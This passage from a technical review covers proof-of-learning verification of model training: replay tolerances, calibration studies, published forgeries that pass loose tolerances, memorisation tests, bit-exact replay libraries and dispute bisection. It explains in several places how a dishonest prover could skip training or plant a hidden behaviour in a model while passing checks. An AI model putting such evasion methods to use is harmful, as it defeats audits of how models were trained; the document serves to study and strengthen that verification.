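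When a model starts from pre-trained weights, the earlier model also needs a valid record, so the product includes that record's chance of acceptance too. Jia and colleagues warn that this could make long chains of models impractical if each record's chance of acceptance is well below 100%.

Using the largest error from the verifier's own run as δ is risky unless that run supplies many segments. Suppose the verifier measures n segments, then checks c segments from an honest prover whose errors follow the same distribution. The largest of all n + c errors is equally likely to be in any of the segments, so:

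chance of rejecting the honest prover = c / (n + c)

If the verifier sets the tolerance to the largest error it measures on its own segments, it needs 990 segments to bring the chance that an honest run fails any of 10 checks down to 1%. With 200 checks, it needs 19,800. Multiplying the largest measured error by a safety margin takes much less computation, but the verifier then has to choose the margin.

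### The smallest and largest tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* describes the problem using two acceptance rates. The verifier wants to accept a high share of honest steps, such as 99%, and a low share of false ones, such as 1%.

The analysis covers one training step from one checkpoint. Hardware noise makes the honest update vary, and the verifier accepts any update within δ of the average honest one. At δ = 0, practically no update passes. As δ increases, the share of honest updates that pass rises continuously towards 100%, so it equals 99% at some δ. The smallest such δ is the tightest tolerance that meets the verifier's 99% requirement.

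The proof assumes that the noise is continuous, so any exact value has probability zero. It covers ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and cosine similarity. A bitwise reproducible step violates this assumption, but every honest update is then identical, so δ can be zero.

If the forger's updates also follow a smooth distribution, the same reasoning gives the largest δ that keeps accepted false steps within the verifier's limit. If this δ is lower than the smallest δ that accepts enough honest steps, no tolerance can meet both requirements. If it is higher, the paper recommends the smaller of the two values.

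A made-up example with a single weight shows both outcomes. Honest updates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. False updates follow an equally wide curve centred some distance away. The verifier wants to accept at least 99% of honest updates and at most 1% of false ones:

| Distance between the two averages | Smallest δ for honest updates | Largest δ for false updates | Can both be met? |
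| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2.58 | 3.67 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.58 | 1.67 | No |

When the averages for honest and false updates are 4 apart, a δ of 2.58 accepts nearly 8% of false updates, while a δ of 1.67 rejects about 9% of honest ones.

A longer checkpoint interval can make the requirements incompatible by increasing the noise in honest updates. If the standard deviation of the honest updates doubled and the false updates stayed the same, the smallest δ would rise to 5.15, which is too high even when the averages are 6 apart.

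Real verification is harder than this example because the verifier doesn't know the average honest update. It compares the prover's checkpoint with a single replay, which is also noisy. If that noise is independent and just as large, the smallest δ in the first row rises to 3.64 and the largest falls to 2.71, so no δ works. Averaging four replays would restore a usable range, from 2.88 to 3.40, but take four times the computation.

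The paper proves that these limits exist but doesn't give a way to calculate them. Finding the smallest δ would require a precise model of the noise, which nobody has. The largest δ depends on how the forger makes false updates, and a forger who learns the tolerance can change methods. The paper leaves open how to construct an optimal tolerance.

### Constant and proportional tolerances

The smallest δ that accepts an honest run can differ from step to step. A constant δ has to cover the noisiest step in the run, so it is looser than necessary everywhere else. The original protocol used a constant δ on the assumption that the noise was identical at every step.

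Suppose the updates shrink from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01 during a run, and the honest error is always 2% of the update. A constant δ of 0.03 accepts every honest step. But this δ is 3% of the largest update, 30% of the middle one and 300% of the smallest, so late in training the tolerance is larger than the update it is meant to check.

The paper's alternative is a tolerance proportional to the update, equal to α times the length of the prover's update or the replayed one, whichever is shorter. The paper suggests starting with α = 1, which limits the angle between the two updates to 60 degrees, while α = 0.5 limits it to 29 degrees. To test whether α = 1 would reject honest provers, the team trained a model with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. All five runs passed.

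A proportional tolerance works less well if some of the noise doesn't shrink with the updates. Saving ResNet-20's weights in 16-bit format typically causes an ℓ2 error of about 0.01 at each checkpoint. If a late segment moves the weights by only 0.01, an honest prover could fail even with α = 1. Saving in 32 bits would remove most of this error. A longer interval could also help by giving the weights more time to move.

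The right value of α also depends on k. If every step moves the weights in the same direction, 100 steps move them 100 times as far as one step. Independent noise that training doesn't magnify would grow only tenfold over those steps, so the segment-relative error would fall to a tenth of its one-step value. If the steps pointed in random directions, the movement would also grow about tenfold and the relative error would stay the same. If the error grew exponentially, the relative error would rise. The verifier therefore needs to calibrate α at the interval it will check, even with a proportional tolerance.

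### SciCheck's calibration

*SciCheck* tests a calibrated tolerance on complete training runs. One scientist publishes a blueprint that specifies the dataset, architecture, settings and training procedure. That scientist and a second, who verifies the run, then each train a model by following the blueprint, starting from different random weights.

The verifier replays segments of its own run and sets the tolerance from the largest segment-relative error it finds:

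δ = the larger of 10 × the verifier's largest error and 0.0001

It then replays ten randomly chosen segments of the other scientist's run, each 50 steps long. The run passes the replay check only if all ten errors are below δ. The checkpoints include the optimiser state and the state of the random image changes.

The study used three types of network with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights: a simple classifier for particle-physics data, a convolutional network that tells cats from dogs, and an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct handwritten digits. All were trained for 25 epochs with Adam. The study had 27 verifiers, one for each combination of three network types, three sizes and three random seeds. Each verifier checked 15 honest runs and 45 dishonest ones.

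On the convolutional network, δ ranged from 5% to 84% of the segment's movement. Because δ is ten times the largest error that the verifiers found in their own honest runs, those errors ranged from 0.5% to 8.4% of the movement. *SciCheck* attributes this variation to convolution routines that don't give exactly the same output each time.

About 3% of the honest convolutional runs failed the replay check despite the tenfold margin, possibly because calibration varied more than the margin allowed. The loosest δ was about 17 times the strictest. One verifier saw an honest error of 8.4% in its own run, which would exceed another verifier's δ of 5%. Those verifiers may have been checking networks of different sizes, so this comparison doesn't prove that calibration caused the failures.

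Two repeat experiments support the same conclusion. In both, the researchers retrained the scientists' runs for the 300,000-weight networks with the same seeds but used new verifier runs. The main experiment had three replay-check failures among honest convolutional runs of that size, and the repeats had none. In one repeat, the verifier trained on only 30% of the other scientist's data, as in the main experiment, so the smaller dataset is unlikely to explain the failures. Calibrating on several runs instead of one would make δ depend less on chance.

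A larger multiplier would also have reduced the failures, but that verifier had little room to raise it before accepting an obvious forgery. A forger who skips a segment and saves the same weights at both ends gets an error of exactly 1. With a multiplier of 12, the loosest δ would have been 1.01, so the forged segment would have passed.

### Detection, storage and cost

*SciCheck* also has a check that doesn't replay anything. It compares statistics from each training step, such as the size and consistency of the gradients, with those from the verifier's run. The researchers tested both checks together against three kinds of cheating: reversing the signs of some gradients, corrupting some of the training data, and skipping the last part of training. They rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data.

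Skipped training was harder to catch:

| Network | Honest runs rejected | Accepted with 10% skipped | Accepted with 30% skipped | Accepted with 50% skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple classifier | 0% | 38% | 2% | 0% |
| Convolutional network | 4.4% | 47% | 4% | 0% |
| Autoencoder | 0% | 31% | 2% | 0% |

Most of these misses came from the sampling rather than the tolerance. If a forger skips 10% of the segments, ten random picks miss all the skipped ones about 35% of the time. Using 29 picks would reduce this to 5%. The statistical check couldn't catch these forgeries because the forgers filled the gap with slightly altered statistics from genuine training. It also rejected some honest convolutional runs, which is why the rate in the table is higher than the 3% for replay alone.

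To save storage, the scientist publishes a single hash covering all the checkpoints from an epoch. The verifier then picks segments from that epoch, and the scientist deletes the rest. This reduced peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping every checkpoint. For the 300,000-weight networks, the costs were:

| Network | Training time | Total verification time | Time to replay ten segments | Storage, all checkpoints | Storage, one epoch at a time |
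| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple classifier | 24.8 s | 51.6 s | 0.38 s | 2,312 MB | 140 MB |
| Convolutional network | 7.0 s | 12.0 s | 0.88 s | 292 MB | 60 MB |
| Autoencoder | 6.2 s | 14.6 s | 0.34 s | 697 MB | 74 MB |

Across all sizes, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. Nearly all of that time went into the verifier's own training run and the statistical check built from it. The method therefore doesn't meet the original protocol's goal that verification require less computation than training. A verifier who checks many runs under one blueprint could spread that time across them, since each extra replay check took less than 1.5 seconds.

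With the storage method, a scientist who learns which segments the verifier picked after each epoch can fabricate the rest of the run without being checked once all ten have appeared. *SciCheck* suggests deciding separately for each segment whether to check it, so that earlier picks reveal nothing about later ones. The researchers didn't build the ledger for publishing hashes. In the experiments, they chose the segments at the start of each run.

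A scientist who alters only one segment, for example to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, has a good chance of escaping detection, because ten picks would find that segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on the length of the run. The study didn't test forgers who design their records to pass replay. It used one dataset for each type of network, and its largest model had about 500,000 weights. All the segments were 50 steps long, so the results don't show how δ should change with the checkpoint interval.

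### Calibrating on different hardware

A verifier who calibrates δ on one machine measures only how much results vary between runs on that machine, which may be much smaller than the difference between its results and those from the prover's machine.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* found that training differed across NVIDIA A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, even with the same software version and random seed and with deterministic settings turned on.

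This is a problem for a rule like *SciCheck*'s, which sets the tolerance at ten times the error in the verifier's own replays. With fully deterministic settings, that error would be zero, and the tolerance would fall to the minimum of 0.0001, or 0.01% of the segment's movement. An honest prover with another type of GPU could easily exceed that, and a larger multiplier wouldn't help.

The verifier could instead train on one type of GPU and replay on another, then repeat this for every pair it expects to encounter. Three GPU types give six pairs, including each type with itself, and ten types give 55. Setting δ from the largest error across all pairs would protect honest provers but make δ too loose for most pairs. A separate δ for each pair would be tighter, but a dishonest prover could then claim to have used whichever GPU has the loosest δ. The verifier also can't trust the prover to measure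 the noise, because a dishonest prover benefits from overstating it.

*TAO* (2025), a system for checking neural-network computations across devices, sets tolerances for individual operations, such as a matrix multiplication. It starts from a limit on the rounding error of each basic arithmetic step:

computed result = exact result × (1 + r), where r is at most u in size

For 32-bit numbers, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In a sum of 10,000 numbers, the worst-case error is about 10,000 times u, relative to the sum of their absolute values. If the rounding errors are independent and partly cancel, the typical error is closer to 100 times u. *TAO* calculates both worst-case and probabilistic limits and combines them with thresholds based on percentiles of the errors measured on representative inputs.

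*TAO* doesn't carry these limits from one operation to the next, describing that as impractical for deep networks. Its theoretical limits therefore can't supply a single δ for a segment of hundreds of training steps. They could help a verifier who checks operations one at a time, but the prover would have to record the inputs and outputs of those operations as well as the weights.

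## What a wide tolerance lets through

A tolerance δ that accepts honest provers on every kind of hardware also accepts some checkpoints that the recorded steps did not produce. How much it lets through depends mainly on the size of δ relative to the distance training moves the weights in one segment.

### What acceptance establishes

When a segment passes, the verifier knows that the saved checkpoint lies within δ of the weights the replay reached. Many other sets of weights lie just as close. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the distance reduces a huge list of weights to a single number, so different checkpoints can all pass. A passing replay therefore shows that the saved checkpoint is plausible but doesn't guarantee that the recorded step produced it.

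In machine unlearning, a model's owner removes the influence of someone's data after training. The owner might offer a training record as proof that the model was never trained on those data. The record can't prove this, because a training step averages the gradients of the examples in its batch, and two different batches can have nearly the same average. For example, gradients of 1 and 3 average 2, and so do gradients of 0 and 4. A verifier who replayed the step with either pair would reach the same weights, so even a tolerance close to zero leaves some doubt about which data the prover used.

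A run that passes on every segment can also have a total error larger than δ, because each segment can be off by up to δ. For ResNet-20 with one checkpoint per epoch and a δ of 0.71, the tolerances of the 200 segments add up to 142, twice the distance between unrelated networks. The verifier can't catch a build-up of small departures by comparing final weights either, because an honest run can end 68.2 away from its own full replay.

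### When δ exceeds the movement

Suppose a segment moves the weights by 0.5 and δ is 0.71. The verifier accepts any checkpoint within 0.71 of the replay's endpoint, including the starting weights, so the segment would pass without any training.

A shorter interval makes this worse if δ stays the same. Suppose that each step late in the ResNet-20 run moves the weights by 0.005, always in the same direction:

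| Interval k | Movement in one segment | δ of 0.71 divided by the movement | δ that keeps this ratio at 0.36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 390 | 1.95 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 12 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 142 | 0.0018 |

If the steps pointed in random directions instead, even a 390-step segment would move the weights by only about 0.1, and δ would exceed the movement at every interval in the table.

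The last column gives the tolerance the verifier would need, but an honest prover may not be able to meet it. The largest honest one-step error for ResNet-20 was about 0.071, roughly 40 times the 0.0018 in the bottom row. A shorter interval therefore tightens the check only if the honest error falls at least as fast as the movement. Some errors, such as the error from saving weights in 16 bits, stay about the same when the interval shrinks.

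### A partly computed segment

A tolerance smaller than the weights' movement over a segment can still be too loose. In one of the convolutional runs in *SciCheck*, the forger skipped the last 10% of training and saved unchanged weights for the rest of the record. Training stopped 35 steps into a 50-step segment. The verifier happened to draw that segment and found a segment-relative error of 0.58. The segment passed because the verifier's calibrated tolerance was 0.65.

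Although only 30% of the steps were missing, the error is almost twice that share. If all 50 steps had moved the weights equally far in one direction, the 15 missing steps would have left an error of 15/50, or 0.30. If the steps had pointed in random directions, distances would have grown with the square root of the number of steps, and the error would have been √(15/50), or about 0.55. The measured error is closer to 0.55, which suggests that the steps partly cancelled each other.

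The same arithmetic shows how many of the 50 steps could be missing at other tolerances, ignoring hardware noise:

| Tolerance δ | Most steps missing, same direction | Most steps missing, random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 32 | 21 |
| 0.84 | 41 | 35 |

The top and bottom rows show the tightest and loosest tolerances that verifiers calibrated for the convolutional networks. Two verifiers following the same procedure could therefore disagree about whether to accept a segment with more than half its steps missing.

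### The bound for random segments

*SciCheck* gives a bound on how often a forged record passes when the verifier replays random segments. Let s be the share of segments that the prover never computed and n the number the verifier draws. Each draw lands on a genuine segment with a probability of 1 − s, so if every uncomputed segment fails its replay:

chance of passing ≤ (1 − s)^n

The exact chance is slightly lower because the verifier doesn't draw the same segment twice. The researchers measured the pass rate at n = 10, with 45 forged runs for each type of network and each share:

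| Share skipped, s | Bound at n = 10 | Measured pass rates | Draws needed to catch 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% | 29 |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% | 9 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 5 |

The 49% comes from the convolutional networks, where 22 of the 45 runs passed. In 21 of those, none of the ten draws landed on a skipped segment. The exact chance of this was 30% per run, so the expected number was about 14 of the 45 runs. If the draws were independent, 21 or more would happen a little over 1% of the time. That is unusual for a single combination of network and share, but less so when there are nine combinations.

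The remaining run was the one with the partly computed segment, and it exposes a gap in the bound. The formula assumes that every altered segment fails when the verifier replays it. If an altered segment instead passes with probability q, the chance becomes:

chance of passing ≤ (1 − s(1 − q))^n

With s = 10% and n = 10, the limit rises from 35% at q = 0 to 60% at q = 0.5 and 100% at q = 1. At q = 1, a verifier could replay every segment and still accept the record, because the weakness is in δ, not in the sampling.

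### Published forgeries and a proportional tolerance

Published forgeries show that this is a practical problem. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, an earlier team's forgery worked on CIFAR-100 at k = 100 and δ = 0.1 but failed at k = 10 and δ = 0.01. The paper's own forgery passed a fixed tolerance of 0.008 even though the verifier checked every segment.

The first result is weaker support for short intervals than it seems, because the total allowance was the same at both settings. The shorter interval had ten times as many segments, each with a tenth of the tolerance. The failure is therefore better evidence about that particular method than about the safety of the smaller values. The second result is more serious for a verifier who follows the rule of setting δ at one hundredth of d_ref, since 0.008 is already slightly stricter than that.

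The paper's proportional tolerance, with α = 1, stopped both forgeries and the others known at the time. The team didn't prove that it would stop new forgeries and left open whether a forger could get past even the best possible tolerance.

The tolerance is still wide at α = 1. If the steps of a 50-step segment pointed in random directions, the rule would accept the segment with up to 24 of them missing.

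*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) reports a similar pattern outside training, in workflows that chain language-model calls and other tools. The verifier reruns a step and compares the meaning of the two text outputs. A fixed threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But it accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the same question, with five reruns each. More reruns didn't help, because they measured the distance more precisely without changing which side of the threshold it fell on.

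A threshold set separately for each execution caught 19 of the 29, while the best fixed threshold that also rejected no honest outputs caught 9. These figures illustrate the danger of calibrating against unrelated outputs, as a verifier does when it treats d_ref as the upper limit for δ. They concern text, so they don't predict detection rates for weights.

### Commitments and joins

Some defences don't depend on weight distance, such as making the prover commit to the whole record before anyone draws the segments. *SciCheck* proposes basing the draws on a number that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. A prover who knew the draws beforehand could compute only those segments and be certain to pass, whatever the tolerance.

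When the prover commits one epoch at a time, the verifier has to decide independently whether to check each segment, but this only slightly lowers the chance of detection. The convolutional runs had 83 segments, and skipping 10% of training affected nine of them. Checking each segment with a probability of 10/83 would miss all nine 31% of the time, compared with 30% for drawing exactly ten. The verifier's workload would vary, though, typically between about 7 and 13 replays.

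The verifier also has to check that the segments join into one run. *SciCheck* records the start and end of each segment separately, and its protocol doesn't yet require the end of one to match the start of the next. A scientist could commit genuine segments from one run and submit the final model from another, and every replay would pass. The verifier can catch this by comparing hashes. Each segment's end weights must match the next segment's start weights, and the last segment's end weights must match the submitted model. Hardware noise doesn't affect this check, because both hashes should come from the same saved weights. The original proof-of-learning record avoids the problem by using a single checkpoint as the end of one segment and the start of the next.

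### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues use the name Proof-of-Training-Data for any protocol that lets a prover convince a verifier of which data produced a model. Their version supplements replay with two defences. The first fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the second tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the data in its segment.

The prover hashes every training example, combines the hashes with a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed. Publicly agreed random-number generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one example gives a different seed, and so unrelated weights and an unrelated order. A forger therefore can't design the data around weights it already knows. The prover may try any of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, so that it can run several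 experiments on the same data. Choi and colleagues argue that finding a useful start this way would take far more attempts than that, but their argument is informal and depends on assumptions about how networks train.

The verifier then has to confirm that training followed this order. For this, Choi and colleagues measure memorisation:

memorisation of an example = average loss on held-out examples − loss on that example

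A language model's memorisation of a text usually jumps during the training segment that contains it and then fades. The verifier samples examples from a segment and counts how many jump by more than the median for the whole training set. If the claimed order were wrong, each example would have a 50% chance of exceeding the median, and 16 or more out of 20 would do so 0.6% of the time.

This test limits the checkpoint interval because it can detect which segment an example belongs to, but not the example's position within the segment. If each epoch is a single segment, the test cannot distinguish one order from another, so the prover must save at least two checkpoints per epoch. For an epoch of 390 steps, k could be at most 195.

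The verifier can run the memorisation tests on every segment because they take only about 1.3% of the computation used in training. It measures the loss on 1% of each segment's examples at the checkpoints before and after the segment, and the loss on equally large samples of held-out data and other training data at the later checkpoint. These are four loss calculations on 1% of the data, and each takes about a third as much computation as training on the same examples. The verifier replays only the segments that look suspicious, plus a few random ones to establish what is normal.

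In the GPT-2 experiments, the 1% sample exposed invented checkpoints even when their loss on held-out data looked normal. It also gave a useful upper limit on how much of the claimed data the prover had left out. Suppose 10% of held-out examples fall below a certain memorisation jump, and 4% of the segment's examples fall below the same level. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so at most about 40% of the segment can be missing. The team tested this with 0%, 5%, 50% and 95% of a segment's data left out, using 20 random seeds. The limit separated honest segments from those with even 5% missing. A high limit doesn't prove that data are missing, so the verifier would replay the segment to check.

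Added data are harder to detect. The verifier can't test for memorisation of texts it doesn't know about, and the 1% sample showed no difference even when the prover had secretly added 50% more data to a segment. The addition did move the weights unusually far, which would lead the verifier to replay that segment, but the verifier would then be relying on weight distance and a tolerance again. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that all their tests could miss a modest addition to a few segments, or a small direct change to the weights that plants a hidden behaviour.

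The memorisation signal also varies with the model and the stage of training. Near the end of training, it was weak for a Pythia model with 70 million weights but still clear for one with 1 billion, even in a sample of 0.1% of the data. The seed defence needs the data in advance, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates data as it trains.

### Later protocols

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) extends Choi and colleagues' approach to declared AI workloads in general. A verifier would rerun random parts of the declared program, and the agreement would also limit the kinds of program the prover may run. Neither measure removes the need to decide how closely a rerun must match the original run.

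*PoLO* (2025) drops both replay and distance. The prover divides training into stages and, at each one, embeds in the model a watermark derived from the previous stage. The verifier checks for the right watermark and adequate accuracy. *PoLO* argues from the design, not from measurements, that forgeries aimed at replay have nothing to exploit. However, because the verifier no longer repeats any of the recorded steps, neither check directly tests whether the claimed data produced the weights.

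*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) keeps replay but shortens it to a single update. After every update, the software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions and stores a hash of the result, along with hashes of the optimiser state and the batch. It then replays a random 1% of updates during training. The full state needs to stay in memory only until the software has finished with that update, so the prover gets checks at k = 1 without saving a checkpoint at every step.

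For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. With 1% of updates checked, the chance of catching at least one of m altered updates is 1 − 0.99^m, which reaches 95% when m is about 300. Liu and Sharma report that detection rates for substituted, added and omitted data closely matched their theory. In the same tests, the statistical method from Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect added data.

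These replays run on the prover's own machine, so the verifier has to trust the checking software. The formal proof assumes there is a cryptographically secure way to show that this software ran correctly. The faster version that Liu and Sharma tested instead uses an obfuscated program, and assumes that a dishonest prover can't copy or change it without invalidating the record.

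## Replays that match exactly

If every honest replay reproduces the prover's weights bit for bit, the verifier can set the tolerance δ to zero. Any difference then means that the recorded steps did not produce the checkpoint, so the partly computed segments that pass under a wide tolerance would all fail.

The verifier can then compare 32-byte hashes instead of weights at the end of each segment, so it needs the full weights only at the start. For an 8-billion-weight model trained with Adam, this cuts the data for each replayed segment from 128 GB to 96 GB.

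The checkpoint interval k no longer affects the accuracy of the check. Because no error builds up, a replay of 78,000 steps ends with the same weights, bit for bit, as 78,000 replays of one step each. The interval still determines how many checkpoints the prover stores and how long each replay takes, so the prover can choose it on those two grounds alone. In principle, the prover could save only the starting weights and rebuild any later checkpoint by training again.

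With exact matching, the verifier must still test the starting weights and can still miss a false segment that it doesn't replay. Because any difference counts as a mismatch, one memory fault or a different library version could make an honest prover fail.

Deterministic library settings didn't make replays exact in the 2021 tests by Jia and colleagues, and such settings don't make results match across GPU architectures. Two other methods aim to produce identical bits on different GPUs. One makes every GPU add numbers in the same order, and the other rounds away the differences.

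### Fixing the order of operations

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a library of neural-network operations with a fixed order of additions. In matrix multiplication, each number in the result is a sum of products. The sums don't depend on one another, so a GPU can compute them in parallel and in any order. RepOps fixes only the order of the additions within each sum. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the GPU can work on a million sums at once, but it must add the 1,000 products in each sum one after another.

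RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines. It uses the deterministic random-number generators in PyTorch and CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs.

The fixed order costs speed, because a GPU normally splits long sums among its threads as well. Arun and colleagues compared training times with those of ordinary PyTorch:

| Model | Weights | GPU | Added training time |
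| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | 1 billion | T4 | 374% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA fine-tuning | 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Training Llama-3.1-1B took nearly five times as long as usual on the T4 but less than twice as long on the A100. Multiplying larger matrices slows down less because it gives the GPU enough separate sums to keep it busy. On an RTX 3090, the added time levelled off at 60–70% for large matrices, compared with about 200% for matrices 256 wide. DistilBERT also uses several operations that the team hadn't optimised.

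RepOps needs only the usual checkpoints and their hashes, with no extra record of each step. Hashing the weights and Adam state took under a second for DistilBERT, about 2.5 seconds for the 1-billion-weight Llama and about 15 seconds for the 8-billion-weight one.

The 2025 version works only in 32-bit format, on one GPU at a time, and on hardware that follows the same floating-point standard. Support for that standard is less common for 16-bit arithmetic. The benchmarks measure speed rather than agreement between GPUs, though the team released a separate demonstration in which some Llama models gave matching results on a CPU and a GPU.

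Gensyn, the company behind the library, wants to use it in a market where anyone can rent out computing power, from data centres to MacBooks. In its announcement, *Verde*, Gensyn rejects proof-of-learning for this purpose because the method gives up strong security guarantees for efficiency.

### Recording the rounding

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh let each GPU add numbers in its own order, then remove the resulting differences by rounding. The prover computes each layer's output in 64-bit format and rounds it to 32 bits before passing it on, and does the same with the gradients in the backward pass. The 64-bit results from two GPUs usually differ only in the last few digits, so they usually round to the same 32-bit number.

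Rounding fails when the two results lie on either side of a midpoint. Rounding to whole numbers shows the problem and the solution:

| Prover's result | Verifier's result | Rounded separately | What the prover logs | Verifier uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4999 | 2.5001 | 2 and 3 | "Down" | 2 |
| 3.0001 | 2.9999 | 3 and 3 | "Ignore" | 3 |

In the top row, the verifier sees that the prover rounded down and does the same. In the bottom row, the prover also rounded down, but logging this would make the verifier wrongly round 2.9999 down to 2. The prover therefore logs a direction only when its result is further than a set threshold from the rounded value. The threshold must allow for the largest disagreement between the GPUs, which varies by layer type.

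The team trained ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The prover and verifier used every pairing of the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti, and their weights matched exactly in every case. Sharing a random seed wasn't enough, because PyTorch produced different random numbers on different GPUs when generating more than 40,960 at a time. The team therefore generated them in smaller groups.

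These are the costs per training step:

| | ResNet-50, 23 million weights | GPT-2, 117 million weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Prover's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log with one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |

The prover takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the baseline, and the verifier takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The baseline is described only as having no rounding or disk writes. If it also ran in 64-bit format, the slowdown compared with ordinary 32-bit training would be much larger, because these GPUs are far slower at 64-bit arithmetic.

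The logs take up a lot of space, and a longer checkpoint interval doesn't shrink them. For ResNet-50, each step's compressed log is slightly larger than a 32-bit copy of the network's weights (92 MB). Training for 100 epochs takes about 78,200 steps, so the logs would total about 7.5 TB.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh report that the logs for GPT-2 take up less than 1/140 of the space of a proof-of-learning record that saves a 2.78 GB checkpoint at every step. A 32-bit copy of GPT-2's weights takes up 0.47 GB, so the 2.78 GB probably includes Adam's state and 64-bit numbers. Even at that size, saving a checkpoint every 140 steps would take up about as much space as the logs.

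The verifier uses almost none of the log. It made about 25 corrections per step out of hundreds of millions of entries for ResNet-50, and about 21 out of tens of millions for GPT-2. When the team rounded more coarsely, by clearing the last five bits of each 32-bit number, the verifier needed no corrections. A prover could save a lot of storage by predicting which entries the verifier would need, but the team left that problem open.

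The log also lets a dishonest prover choose either rounding direction wherever the two GPUs' values fall on opposite sides of a midpoint, and the verifier will follow that choice. With 25 such choices in a step, the prover has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible combinations.

The team argues that choosing rounding directions gives the prover too little freedom to plant a chosen behaviour, since the prover must still use the agreed data and settings. In their tests, models trained on different GPUs without any correction ended 1.1 apart in ℓ2 distance, compared with 133.2 for models trained on the same data in a different order. However, no one in these runs chose the rounding directions to do harm. The published correction rule also compares only the directions, so a careful verifier should check that its own result is close to a midpoint before copying the prover's direction.

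Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the GPUs' disagreements will stay within the extra digits. They also point out that the method needs a higher precision than the model's own, while RepOps needs no rounding log. However, they overstate the log's efficiency by attributing 18 MB per step to the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2, when that figure was measured on the 117-million-weight version.

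### Narrowing a dispute to one step

With both methods, a second party can repeat the whole run, which is a stricter check than sampling. In Verde, a client gives the same job to two or more provers. If they return different weights, a referee with little computing power can determine who is wrong, as long as at least one prover is honest. In total, this takes at least twice the computation of a single run.

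The referee can find the disputed step by repeated halving. Suppose two parties claim to have run the same 78,000 steps from the same starting weights but disagree about the final weights. The referee asks both for the hash of their weights after step 39,000. The dispute lies in the second half of the run if the hashes match and in the first half if they differ. The referee repeats this on the disputed half until one step remains.

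If the two runs first differ at step 50,000, the search begins like this:

| Round | Step compared | Hashes | Disputed steps left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39,000 | Match | 39,000 |
| 2 | 58,500 | Differ | 19,500 |
| 3 | 48,750 | Match | 9,750 |
| 4 | 53,625 | Differ | 4,875 |

The parties always agree at the start of the disputed part and disagree at its end. Each round halves that part, and at most 17 rounds are needed to reach a single step, because 16 halvings cover only 65,536 steps and 17 cover 131,072. The referee loads the weights that both parties accept, runs that step and checks whose hash is correct.

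Neither party can change its answers during the search if it has committed to them beforehand. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh use a Merkle tree for this. Each party hashes its checkpoints, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. It publishes that hash, which commits it to all the others.

Halving is cheap for the referee, but the parties need a hash for every step the referee asks about. If they hashed only their saved checkpoints, the search stops at a segment. Each party must then replay that segment, hashing the weights after every step, before the search can continue:

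| Interval k | Segments | Rounds to find the segment | Steps each party replays | Rounds to find the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 6,500 | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| 390 | 200 | 8 | 390 | 9 |
| 7,800 | 10 | 4 | 7,800 | 13 |
| 78,000 | 1 | 0 | 78,000 | 17 |

The total is 17 rounds at every checkpoint interval k, so k changes only the storage and the replay work. Each party repeats 0.5% of training with one checkpoint per epoch, but must repeat the whole run if there are no intermediate checkpoints.

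Arun and colleagues reduce storage by saving more checkpoints only where they turn out to matter. Each prover saves, say, 20 evenly spaced checkpoints during training. Once the referee has found the disputed segment, the provers replay it and save 20 more within it, and so on. If each pass saves N checkpoints, the share of training that a prover repeats is:

repeated share = 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …

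For 78,000 steps and N = 20, each prover replays 3,900 steps, then 195, then about 10, for a total of about 4,100 steps, or 5.3% of the run. With N = 100, the replayed share falls to about 1%, but storing 32-bit weights for the 8-billion-weight Llama takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes. Arun and colleagues don't use halving within a pass. With so few checkpoints, it's quicker to send all the hashes at once.

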